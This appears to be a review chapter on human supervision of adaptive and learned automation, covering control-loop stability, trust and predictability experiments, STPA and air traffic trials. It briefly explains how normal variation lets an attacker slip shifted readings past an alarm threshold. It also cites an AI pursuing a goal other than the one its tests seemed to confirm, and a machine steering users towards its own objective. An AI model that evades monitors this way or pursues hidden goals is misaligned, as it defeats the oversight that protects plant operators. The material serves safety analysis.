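The forceful operator loses about three quarters of the margin, while the most cautious operator loses less than a fifth. An operator who has to wait for readings should therefore make smaller corrections, which slows the recovery even further.

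Variation accumulates when a command passes through several uncertain components, because their gains multiply. If two independent components each have a mean gain of 1 and a variance of 0.6, the variance of the combined gain is $1.6^2 - 1 = 1.56$. The limit for an operator with $K = 0.8$ is 1.5, so the chain is unstable even though each component would pass if tested separately.

A level can also damp variation. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives the example of hysteresis, in which the threshold for switching one way differs from the threshold for switching back. A chiller that starts when demand rises above 52% and stops when it falls below 48% does not respond to small fluctuations around 50%. A chain of several unstable components may instead amplify such fluctuations.

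Larwood and colleagues trace such a failure through an imaginary air traffic system in which an AI recommends a landing order. The recommended order changes often because of small changes in the data. Controllers who can't keep up may start to ignore the system, or may accept its recommendations without understanding them. The example shows how to look for a problem during design, but it is not evidence of how often controllers respond in either way.

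People can also amplify errors, because their mistakes create more work. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (Hubbard, Kott and Martin, 2016) models a headquarters whose wrong commands produce new requests from the field, and whose accuracy falls along an S-shaped curve as its workload rises. A hypothetical control room makes 7% of its decisions wrongly at 12 an hour and 50% wrongly at 20, and each mistake creates 1.5 new requests. If 11 other requests arrive each hour, the workload settles at about 12.4 decisions an hour. If 12 arrive, the workload keeps rising, because each extra request raises the error rate and so creates more requests. A learned component could cause this change by sending a few more puzzling cases to the control room.

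In simulations of a larger hierarchy, Hubbard and colleagues found that performance stayed nearly constant as the load rose and then collapsed quickly. Overload spread from a unit to its superiors and then to their other subordinates. A component that moved tasks away from struggling units raised the load at which performance collapsed. Letting staff fix mistakes locally also helps. If each mistake in the control room created only 0.5 requests, 12 orders an hour would settle at about 12.5 decisions. The model is deliberately abstract, and most evidence for the S-shaped curve comes from simple laboratory tasks, not from teams.

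### Controllers that adapt until they fail

The gain model keeps $K$ fixed, but an adaptive controller can change $K" by itself and make a stable loop unstable. Engineers had reason to worry about this after an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive controller crashed in 1967. Around 1980, theorists nevertheless proved that several kinds of adaptive controller were stable.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) challenged the assumptions of those proofs in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect. But every physical plant has fast dynamics that its designer leaves out of the model, such as the inertia of a valve, and is subject to disturbances that nobody can remove, such as 60 Hz electrical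 hum.

These controllers adjust each setting by multiplying the error by a measured signal and adding up the results over time. If a disturbance makes the error and the signal oscillate together, their product does not average to zero, so the sum keeps growing and the setting drifts until it excites dynamics that the designer left out of the model.

Under a simplified rule, a controller starts at $K = 0.8$ and raises $K$ at each step by 0.01 times the squared error. A disturbance it cannot cancel keeps the temperature 0.5 °C too high at some steps and 0.5 °C too low at others. $K$ then rises by 0.0025 per step and reaches the limit of 2 after 480 steps, or five days. If the real plant has one step of delay that the designer left out, the limit is 1 and $K$ reaches it in 20 hours. Halving the disturbance only slows the drift by a factor of four.

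Rohrs and colleagues confirmed the instability in simulations. In one, the output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation while a controller setting kept drifting, until the loop became unstable. A supervisor who watched only the output would have seen nothing wrong until late in the run.

The paper concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs." The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) also cites examples of instability from Egardt (1979) and Ioannou and Kokotovic (1983). Researchers responded with robust adaptive control, which changes the adjustment rule so that disturbances can't make the settings drift indefinitely.

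One remedy is a dead zone, in which the controller stops adapting while the error is small enough to come from disturbance alone. Another, called σ-modification, continually pulls the setting back towards zero. This method is simple, but according to *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024), it leaves the plant with an error whose size nobody can calculate in advance, and the setting no longer gives a reliable estimate of the plant's true properties.

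Designers can also confine the setting to a fixed range, a method called projection. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved that this keeps all the loop's signals bounded for a class of simple plants that includes Rohrs's example, whatever target the operator sets (*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, 2013). In the simplified rule, a cap of 0.9 on $K$ would keep the loop stable even with the hidden delay. The proof requires the designer to know limits on the plant's behaviour, and a bounded error can still be larger than a building or an aircraft can tolerate. Operating envelopes similarly limit a controller's commands, but from outside the controller.

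Even a controller that follows its target well may have learned the wrong settings. It learns the right ones only if its signals vary enough to reveal how the plant responds, a condition called persistent excitation. A plant that holds a steady temperature for weeks provides little of this information. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes a result called bursting. During a quiet period, small disturbances move the settings towards the stability limit. The output then starts to oscillate, which gives the controller enough information to readjust. The plant becomes quiet again with new settings, which may also be wrong.

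To the operator, a burst looks like a short fault that clears for no apparent reason. The same process may already have started again, though the operator would naturally conclude that the problem has gone. Deliberately varying the target would help the controller learn but would disturb the plant it is supposed to keep steady.

These guarantees extend only partly to neural networks. According to the same review, many stability proofs cover networks in which only the last layer adapts. Researchers had found very few solutions for networks that also adapt their inner layers, because convergence is then very hard to prove. A supervisor can't assume that a proof for an adaptive controller also applies to a deep network that keeps learning during operation.

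### A supervisor and a machine that adapt to each other

Supervisors also learn, so the loop may contain two adapting controllers. Suppose the operator and the optimiser both correct the same temperature error, removing fractions $K_h$ and $K_m$ of it:

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - K_h - K_m)\,e_t.$$

If the operator and the optimiser each correct by 1.1 times the error, either could control the plant alone, because each correction would overshoot and leave only a tenth of the error. Together they multiply the error by −1.2, so it grows. To each, the plant would appear to overreact because of the other's corrections. If both reduced their corrections at the same rate, they could reach a stable balance. If the optimiser responded to the swings by correcting harder, the operator would have to correct less.

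Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied mutual adaptation in three experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on the hidden action of a machine that was minimising a different cost function.

One experiment varied only how fast the machine adapted. When it adapted slowly, people and machine settled near a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its action alone. When it adapted quickly, they settled where the person in effect led and the machine followed, which was better for the person. A vendor who adjusts a component's learning rate can therefore change how its users behave, even if the component's goal stays the same.

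In another experiment, the machine used a more powerful method. It tried slightly different rules for responding to the person, measured which gave it a lower cost, and moved towards that rule. Repeated adjustments shifted people's actions to the point that was best for the machine and raised the people's own cost. People were still choosing the best available action for the bar they could see, but this did not protect them because the machine was changing which action was best.

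The task involved controlling one number over a short series of trials, so it may not predict what trained operators do over months. It does show that supervisors can adapt correctly to a component and still end up working towards the component's objective instead of their own.

An engineer may not be able to tell from the logs of such a loop who changed. If the error multiplies by −0.6 at each step, the engineer can work out only the sum of the two gains, $K_h + K_m = 1.6$. The operator could be correcting gently and the optimiser strongly, or the reverse. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) makes a similar criticism of research on devices that people control through the electrical activity of their muscles. It argues that the recorded data show how person and decoder behave together, but do not in general determine how the person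 adapts. In the cooling plant, recording the optimiser's commands separately would allow the engineer to work out each gain, but would still not show how the operator would adapt to a different optimiser.

### Variation as cover for an attack

The scatter that hides small faults can also hide deliberate interference. Suppose an alarm sounds when a reading is more than three standard deviations above its normal average, and an attacker shifts the reading by 4 units. If the readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that a single reading sets off the alarm is

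$$P\left(Z > 3 - \frac{4}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. With $\sigma = 1$, the alarm catches the shift about 84% of the time. With $\sigma = 2$, the threshold moves from 3 units to 6, and the alarm catches it only about 16% of the time.

Keeping the threshold at 3 units when the spread doubles would bring detection back up to 69%, but a plant that takes 96 readings a day would go from about one false alarm a week to more than six a day. More readings also help if the attack lasts. With the higher threshold and independent readings, the chance of at least one alarm reaches 82% after ten readings, or two and a half hours.

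The alarms that sound also become less informative. If one reading in 10,000 is malicious, about one alarm in 17 is real at the smaller spread and about one in 86 at the larger. Operators who have investigated dozens of false alarms have good reason to doubt the next one. An attacker who knows the normal spread can also choose a shift that operators will mistake for the component's usual behaviour.

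Assuming a normal distribution makes this calculation simple, but a component with rare, large deviations does not follow one. A threshold based on the component's standard deviation could produce many more false alarms than expected, or could let larger attacks go undetected if the rare deviations inflate the measured standard deviation.

### Finding unsafe commands before they happen

These models require values for gain, delay and spread that designers often don't have. Designers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for failures without those values. STPA grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, so a system can be dangerous even if every part works as designed.

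Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback comes back. For each command, they look for situations in which it would be unsafe, and finally for the causes of those situations. STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe control action. Applied to the cooling operator's command to take over from the optimiser, they are:

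| Unsafe control action | Example | How variation can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The operator leaves a faulty optimiser running | A wrong target looks like normal scatter |
| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The operator disconnects a sound optimiser just before a hot afternoon | An unusual but correct target looks like a fault |
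| The controller gives the command at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The operator takes over after the building has overheated | The operator waits for more readings to be sure |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The operator reconnects the optimiser after one good reading | One normal output seems to prove that the fault has gone |

The causes often lie in the controller's process model, which is its representation of the system below it. For a human controller, this is the mental model. An operator who believes that every fault shows up in the next reading will reconnect the optimiser too soon, even if the screen, the switch and the valves all work.

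*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a person who controls a process that contains an AI. It lists ways the person's process model can be wrong. The AI may be less capable than the person believes, may have changed through an update or continued learning, or may face conditions unlike those in its training. It may also pursue a different goal from the one its tests seemed to confirm.

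Barrett and colleagues also note that when an AI acts faster than a person can react, the person has to act on predictions, but the AI's speed and complexity make it hard to predict. If the optimiser acts every fifteen minutes, an operator who can't predict it can wait for feedback, but not if it acts every few milliseconds.

Barrett and colleagues cover one simple arrangement during normal operation. They exclude AI that acts as an automated controller between the person and the process, layers of management, and interactions between AI agents. The cooling plant fits this arrangement only if an analyst treats the optimiser, valves and chiller as one process under the operator, which hides how variation passes between them. Their worked example, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to find bomb threats in chat messages, is hypothetical. They did not compare their framework with others,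 and they say that no method can guarantee finding every hazard.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three more varied systems: a statistical sepsis warning for premature babies, a learned controller for insulin doses and image generators for storyboards. They found that its main concepts still applied, but analysts had to adapt the steps for opaque models and complex outputs. The insulin controller acts without a person in the loop, so it is closer to a learned optimiser than Barrett's arrangement. The case studies show that analysts can use STPA to find hazards in such systems. They do not measure whether the systems become safer, and STPA does not estimate how often a hazard will occur.

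### Whether a good controller must contain a model

STPA gives every controller a process model. A well-known theorem from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 cybernetics paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seems to explain why, but it proves much less than the title claims. It does not show that a supervisor needs an accurate model of a learned component to control it well.

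Conant and Ashby considered a system in some state, a regulator that chooses an action, and an outcome that depends on both. They called a regulator good if it made the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, as low as possible. If a regulator's actions in one state lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing an action that leads to whichever of those outcomes is more common overall, so it is not good in this sense. All the actions a good regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of those actions makes the regulator simpler without changing any outcome.

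Conant and Ashby called a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state a model. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 °C has such a rule, though it can't predict anything. A regulator that takes the same action in every state also satisfies their theorem, if that action is best. The proof does not require the regulator to represent how the system works or to predict its next state.

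The theorem also defines a good regulator narrowly, as one that minimizes the entropy of outcomes. A building that stays at 35 °C all year meets this standard because its temperature is perfectly predictable, so the entropy is zero. The theorem also lets the regulator's action depend on the system's full state, whereas an operator sees only a few readings. It does imply that, in this setting, a regulator never needs randomness to achieve the best result.

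Adaptive control is direct evidence against the stronger claim, since an adaptive controller can follow its target even after learning the wrong settings. The internal model principle is a stronger result from control theory, but it concerns disturbances. It says that if a linear controller completely cancels a persistent disturbance, even when the plant differs slightly from the one it was designed for, the controller must contain a mechanism that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance.

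*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a more recent account, lists four requirements for being in control: the ability to set goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; subsystems with compatible goals; and requisite variety. It does not list a model as a separate requirement. Requisite variety, another of Ashby's ideas, means enough capacity to counter the disturbances that occur, including the ability to act often enough. An operator who understood the optimiser perfectly but could not override it would lack requisite variety.

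An operator who uses $K = 0.8$ without delay can control the optimiser without knowing how it chooses its targets, provided that the optimiser's gain stays positive and below 2.5. Adaptive controllers are meant to work with little prior knowledge, but the classical proofs for them still require the designer to know which way the plant moves in response to a command. The gain model suggests that a supervisor can work with a few such facts about the direction, size and delay of the response, as long as they stay true when the learned component changes.

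## Laboratory experiments: how people predict an inconsistent system

Supervisors usually have to learn such facts by watching the component at work. Experimenters test how well people do this by showing volunteers a system's past behaviour and asking what it will do next, or whether they would rely on it. The volunteers are rarely professionals and the tasks are simple, but an experimenter can add randomness to a system while keeping everything else the same, which is almost impossible in a working plant.

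### Feeling able to predict and predicting correctly

Prediction correctness is how often a person correctly predicts what the system will do. Perceived predictability is how well the person feels able to predict it. Operators who can't predict the cooling optimiser will check the screen more often if they know they can't, but they have no reason to check if they feel able to.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measured both in the same people. They first built a questionnaire of six statements, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and their score is the average. To check that scores reflect randomness, they showed each of 200 people one of five versions of an invented program that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. The least consistent version scored two points lower than the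 most consistent.

The main experiment, with another 200 people, used a working program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program looks up a score for each word in a public list, adds the scores and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. It makes systematic mistakes. It does not account for negation, so it calls "Not bad!" negative, and it treats contractions differently from full forms, so "I do not like it!" comes out negative and "I don't like it!" positive.

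The researchers made the program non-deterministic by adding a random number to each word's score. They drew these numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 (medium noise) or 0.8 (high noise). Twenty-five people used each noisy version and saw no explanations. The other 150 people used the noiseless program in six groups of 25. Each group saw either no explanation, a heatmap that coloured the most important words, or a bar chart of the same importance values. Three of these six groups could also type in their own sentences and see the verdict.

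In the training phase, each person saw 20 reviews with the program's verdicts, half of them wrong. Some reviews appeared twice, so people could notice if the program gave the same review different verdicts. In the prediction phase, they read 20 new reviews and predicted the program's verdict on each. The noiseless program misjudged half of these as well, so someone who answered with each review's true sentiment would have been right only half the time. To do better, people had to learn patterns in the program's errors. They then filled in the predictability questionnaire and others on trust and related attitudes.

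Noise clearly made people's predictions less accurate. The researchers' statistical model implies a fall of about 15 percentage points at medium noise and 17 at high noise, though the difference between the two noise levels could easily be chance. Perceived predictability did not fall, and its estimated change from no noise to high noise was a rise of less than 0.1 on the seven-point scale, well within chance.

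Part of the loss in correctness may have been unavoidable. Suppose a four-word review has a total score of 0.8. Medium noise on each word gives the total a standard deviation of $0.4\sqrt{4} = 0.8$, so the total drops below zero, and the verdict flips, with probability

$$P(Z < -1) \approx 16\%,$$

ignoring a cap that the researchers placed on extreme scores. At high noise the verdict flips 31% of the time. Even someone who knew every word's score could then predict only 84% or 69% of the verdicts on such reviews.

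The paper does not specify whether the researchers scored predictions against the noisy program's own verdicts or against the noiseless ones. The ceiling applies in the first case. In the second, people predicted worse because they had learned less from inconsistent examples. In both cases the program was harder to predict, so people's ratings should have fallen.

The form of explanation had the opposite effects. People who saw heatmaps rated the program about 0.3 points more predictable than people who saw bar charts with the same information, but they did not predict it any better. The difference in ratings disappeared among people who had tried out their own sentences. A vendor could therefore make operators feel better able to predict an optimiser by redesigning its screen, without improving their predictions.

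Across all 200 people, perceived predictability and prediction correctness were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Schuff and colleagues still report that perceived predictability predicts correctness, based on a moderate relation in a model that also included trust, time taken and other variables. In the same model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less well. Because the relation with perceived predictability appears only after adjusting for the other variables, a manager who asked operators how predictable they found a system would learn little about how well they could predict it.

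Schuff and colleagues suggest that people failed to notice the noise because they could read the reviews themselves. Someone who finds it obvious that "Super good place!" is positive may feel that they understand a program that labels it positive. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a mechanism better than they do. People had no opinions of their own to rely on when judging the invented shape program, and in that experiment their ratings did respond to randomness. The two experiments also differed in how much randomness people saw, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. If it is right, experienced operators may be especially prone to the illusion, since they have strong views about what a sensible optimiser would do on a hot afternoon.

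The finding that noise left perceived predictability unchanged is less certain than the finding that it reduced correctness. The researchers tested the effect on perceived predictability in a model that held constant each person's score on another questionnaire, about how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems. The two scores had a correlation of 0.86, so if noise lowered both, holding one constant could hide the fall in the other. Only 50 people used a noisy program. None of them had explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped people notice the noise.

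The participants were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They saw 20 examples and never had to act on their predictions, whereas an operator may see thousands of an optimiser's responses and has to deal with the consequences. The researchers chose a simple word-counting program so that the explanations would match how it actually produced its outputs, which no one can guarantee for a large language model. They caution that the size of the effects may change with longer use, higher stakes or more complex systems.

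### Learning where a component fails

An operator can often manage without predicting a system's exact output, as long as they know when it is likely to be wrong. A system's error boundary separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. If the cooling optimiser fails only on humid mornings, an operator who has learned this can override it then and leave it alone the rest of the time.

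Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn an AI's error boundaries in a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different colours, shapes and sizes came down the line, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to treat each one as defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while computing earned nothing. The researchers assigned the defects by a random rule, so workers could not learn to spot them and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

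Workers learned by trial and error. In one case, Marvin failed on every small circle. The worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those. She later accepted a small red circle again and lost more money. She began to act as if colour was irrelevant only after that, about 45 rounds into the game.

Teams earned more when the boundary was simpler, with Marvin failing on one kind of object rather than two, such as red squares and small circles. They also generally earned more when each object had fewer visible features, because workers had fewer possible patterns to consider.

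The researchers then made the boundary random. They defined a problem region, such as small circles, and varied how often Marvin failed inside and outside it. If Marvin fails with probability $p$, accepting its recommendation earns on average

$$4(1-p) - 16p = 4 - 20p \text{ cents},$$

so accepting pays only when Marvin fails less than 20% of the time.

| Failure rate outside the region | Failure rate inside the region | Average pay for accepting outside | Average pay for accepting inside | Workers' choices |
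|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4 cents | −16 cents | Improved over time |
| 0% | 85% | 4 cents | −13 cents | Improved over time |
| 0% | 70% | 4 cents | −10 cents | Improved over time |
| 15% | 85% | 1 cent | −13 cents | Stayed near 50% correct |

The share of workers making the right choice rose over the game when the boundary was one-sided, meaning that Marvin failed only inside the region, but barely improved when it was two-sided. The limit that randomness puts on how often anyone could be right was not the obstacle, because a worker who accepted everything outside the region and computed everything inside it would have been right on 85% of objects.

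The incentives may explain some of the failure. In the one-sided games, a worker who had learned the region earned 4 cents for each object accepted outside it. In the two-sided game, such a worker earned an average of 1 cent each time, with a 15% chance of losing 16 cents, so a cautious worker might reasonably have pressed "compute" every time.

It is also hard to discover that accepting pays at all. The worker has to recognise that a 15% failure rate is below the 20% break-even point. To estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about

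$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{0.025^2} \approx 204$$

accepted objects. The large difference between 15% and 85% would show up much sooner, but noticing it does not settle whether to accept. A repeat of the experiment with a smaller penalty for errors could separate workers who failed to learn the boundary from workers who learned it and found it not worth using.

In the game with failure rates of 0% and 70%, fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin in rounds where it was right. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that randomness makes trust difficult. But if those rounds fell inside the problem region, distrust was the better choice, because accepting Marvin's recommendation there loses 10 cents on average.

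Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying, which left about 19 per condition. This exclusion probably makes learning look easier than it is for an average person. Even the better-scoring workers who remained did poorly on the two-sided boundary.

As Bansal and colleagues point out, a deterministic component's failures can look just as random if the machine uses features the person can't see. An operator whose screen rounds off the readings the optimiser uses therefore faces the same learning problem as Marvin's workers.

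Other experiments have added little to the evidence from these four conditions. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI error affect the performance of people who work with AI. It remains largely unknown whether scattered errors at a rate below 15% would have the same effect, or whether weeks of practice would overcome it.

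### Updates that break what people have learned

An error boundary that operators have learned well can become outdated when the vendor changes the component. *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a companion study from the same year by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, showed that updating to a more accurate model can make the person and the AI together perform worse, because the new model can fail on inputs where the person had learned to trust the old one.

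The payoffs from the assembly-line game show how this can happen. Suppose Marvin misjudges 20 objects in every 100, all of them small circles. A worker who knows this accepts its judgment on the other 80 and earns 320 cents. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 90%, but its 10 errors are now all large squares. The worker still accepts the same 80 objects. She earns 280 cents on the 70 that Marvin gets right and loses 160 cents on the 10 it gets wrong, so her pay falls by more than half, to 120 cents.

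If the 10 remaining errors had all been small circles, she would have kept earning 320 cents without changing anything. Once she had worked out which small circles Marvin now handled, she could have earned 360. Bansal and colleagues call an update of this kind backward compatible, a term from software engineering for a new version that still works with whatever relied on the old one. They measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

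$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}.$$

The compatible update scores 100%. The other one scores 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, although both new versions are equally accurate.

Developers can train for compatibility by penalising new errors on cases that the old model handled correctly. This can reduce accuracy somewhat, because the model is no longer trained for accuracy alone, so developers have to decide how much loss to accept. A small loss may be worthwhile if operators will rely on the component immediately after the update, but the more accurate version may serve them better in the long run if they have time to retrain.

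Like accuracy, this measure does not capture changes from one acceptable answer to another. To assess predictability, plant staff would also need to measure how often the output changes noticeably, whether or not it is correct.

### Variation and trust

If people do not notice randomness for themselves, a designer could show it to them. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tried this with 19 people at their university, most of them doctoral or master's students. Each person took one question, such as who invented the lightbulb or how to balance work and life, and read answers from the language model GPT-4. In one condition they saw a single answer. In two others they saw ten answers and imagined they had asked the question ten times. One of the ten-answer displays also highlighted similar passages in the same colour.

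The questionnaires showed no significant effect on trust, workload or how humanlike the model seemed. With 19 people spread over four questions, the study could have detected only large effects. GPT-4 is also now several generations old. The interviews are more informative, because people drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of variation. When asked whether they knew what the system would do next time, one participant answered "Absolutely not." Another took differing answers as evidence that the model knew many facts, and a third found the variation humanlike.

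Several participants treated agreement among the answers as evidence that they were correct. One said that if the main answer never changed, they would not even check it with a search engine. Such agreement can mislead, as it does in the study's logic puzzle, which asks which of three women, Keira, Clarissa and Olive, has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, so she cannot have one, and the right answer is Clarissa. Of the ten answers the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira. Some of these later contradict themselves, but a reader who skimmed the openings and went with the majority would have chosen the wrong person.

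Supervisors also differ in how their trust responds to good and bad performance. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 people to supervise a simulated team of robots searching a 50 by 50 km area for 30 survivors. The robots moved in a ring, which the supervisor could widen to search faster or narrow to detect survivors more reliably. Supervisors could also solve subtraction problems at the same time for extra points. They reported every rise or fall in their trust, and if they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the program paused and prompted them for a report.

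The researchers fitted a model in which trust $T$ at each moment depends on its previous value and on recent performance $P$:

$$T_{k+1} = A\,T_k + B\,P_k + G.$$

They let $A$, $B$ and $G$ differ between periods when the robots were doing well and periods when they were doing badly, then grouped people with similar values of $A$. About 59% of people (29) responded in a roughly balanced way. Trust fell quickly and recovered slowly in about 33% (16), and rose quickly and fell slowly in 8% (4). The last group is too small to describe reliably.

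The model also gives the second group oddly negative values of $B$, which means that better performance slightly lowers their trust if everything else stays the same. Recent performance probably explains little of what these people reported. For two of the groups, the shared model's worst errors in a second session were smaller than those of models fitted to individuals. Williams and colleagues attribute this to people who responded differently in the two sessions.

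A supervisor's trust is therefore a poor sign of how consistent a component is. The same run of bad luck can leave one operator ready to switch the optimiser off for days and barely change another's trust. Because the experiment measured trust, not prediction, it can't show which group understood the robots better. Schuff and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the group with the most trust in the robots understood them best.

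### When varying reliability improves monitoring

In the experiments with noisy predictions and random error boundaries, inconsistency made people perform worse. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a well-known monitoring experiment that found the opposite. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the simulation for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

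The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the automation's failures than those with variable reliability, which the researchers called complacency. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very well and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Complacency in this sense appears when other work competes for attention, as it does in most control rooms.

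A year earlier, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) described an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. The automation monitored four gauges, and in every ten-minute block 16 malfunctions pushed a pointer away from its normal position. The automation caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) at the high level of reliability and 9 (56.25%) at the low level. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

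People with variable automation caught more than 80% of its misses after the fourth block. People with constant automation continued to catch few, with no significant difference between good and poor automation. Both groups faced an average of 4.5 misses per block, so extra practice does not explain the variable group's better performance. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

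The researchers had predicted this result from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device early if they meet it in an unchanging form. Someone whose automation behaves the same way for the first half hour decides how much to rely on it and stops checking. Changes in reliability keep the person from settling on a level of reliance.

The finding is compatible with the experiments on prediction because it concerns vigilance, which means continuing to look for failures rather than knowing beforehand when they will come. Parasuraman's participants did not have to predict which malfunctions the automation would miss. A missed malfunction showed up as a displaced pointer, and anyone who looked at the gauge in time could correct it. Bansal's workers had to accept or reject a recommendation before they could see whether it was wrong, so watching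 more closely would not have saved them the 16 cents.

"Constant" describes only the automation's failure rate. Even the constant automation missed two or seven malfunctions per block. Malfunctions came at unpredictable times in both groups, and participants had no obvious way to foresee which ones it would miss. The experiment therefore compares a steady error rate with a changing one, and does not test a deterministic component that never surprises its users.

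Variation can keep supervisors alert only if they notice it. In the 1992 experiment, the number of misses jumped between two and seven every ten minutes, and each miss was visible on a gauge. Schuff's participants apparently did not notice that a program had become less predictable, even though some of its examples appeared twice. Tan et al. describe a harder case they call silent reliability degradation, in which the system gives no sign that it has become less reliable and operators have to infer this from a few scattered errors while they work. An optimiser whose targets slowly become less accurate would give its operator little of the stimulation that kept Parasuraman's variable group alert.

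Alertness gained through unreliability also has a price in errors. The variable automation caught 71.9% of malfunctions on average. If its users caught 80% of the rest, the person and the machine together caught

$$0.719 + 0.281 \times 0.8 \approx 94\%.$$

Automation that caught a steady 87.5% would reach the same total if its users noticed only 55% of its misses. At a steady 95%, it would exceed that total unmonitored. A plant would gain nothing in ordinary operation by making a good component erratic to keep its operators alert.

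Supervisors need to stay alert because the automation may, on rare occasions, stop working altogether. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been 99% to 100% reliable until then, but their experiment did not test reliability that high. At 99%, with 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, the automation would miss about one an hour, so a two-hour experiment would give about two chances to see whether each participant was still watching.

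## Simulator and flight tests with trained controllers and pilots

Unlike crowdworkers, professionals have habits formed over years of work. An air traffic controller who sees two aircraft converging may have a solution in mind before a computer offers one. Trials with professionals can test what happens when a system's answer differs from an expert's, and when the expert and the system adapt to each other under time pressure.

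These trials involve few participants and limited danger. The air traffic experiment below had 16 participants, and the first tests of a neural network in a fighter's flight controls used two pilots, too few to separate the system's effects from the pilots' own habits. Test pilots are also unusually good at handling odd aircraft and describing what is wrong with them. The experimenters made sure that all the advice given in the simulator was safe, and engineers capped what the network could do in flight, so neither kind of trial shows how professionals would cope with a system that was badly wrong.

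### Advice copied from the controller's own past

Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst wanted to know whether air traffic controllers would accept a machine that solved problems exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers faked one, as Westin describes in *Strategic Conformance* (2017).

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland worked through two-minute scenarios in a simulated square of airspace 50 nautical miles wide. In each scenario, two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. The controllers could change an aircraft's heading or speed but not its altitude. The researchers recorded every solution. They used each scenario four times, rotating the map and renaming the exit points so that the controllers would not notice the repetition.

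Two weeks later the same controllers came back, and an "automation advisory" proposed a solution to each conflict. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal. Half the proposals were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were of a colleague's different but workable ones. The controllers were told that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Afterwards, they reported that they had not recognised their own solutions.

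They accepted 75.0% of the replays of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. Westin uses the term "strategic conformance" for the match between how a machine appears to solve problems and how its operator does. The experiment is good evidence that this match affects acceptance.

Traffic had almost as large an effect, with controllers accepting 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the advice fully. If so, a high acceptance rate can mean that the advice is good, that it is familiar, or that controllers lacked time to check it. Since all the advice was safe, the experiment can't show whether controllers would have caught a dangerous proposal that resembled their own solutions.

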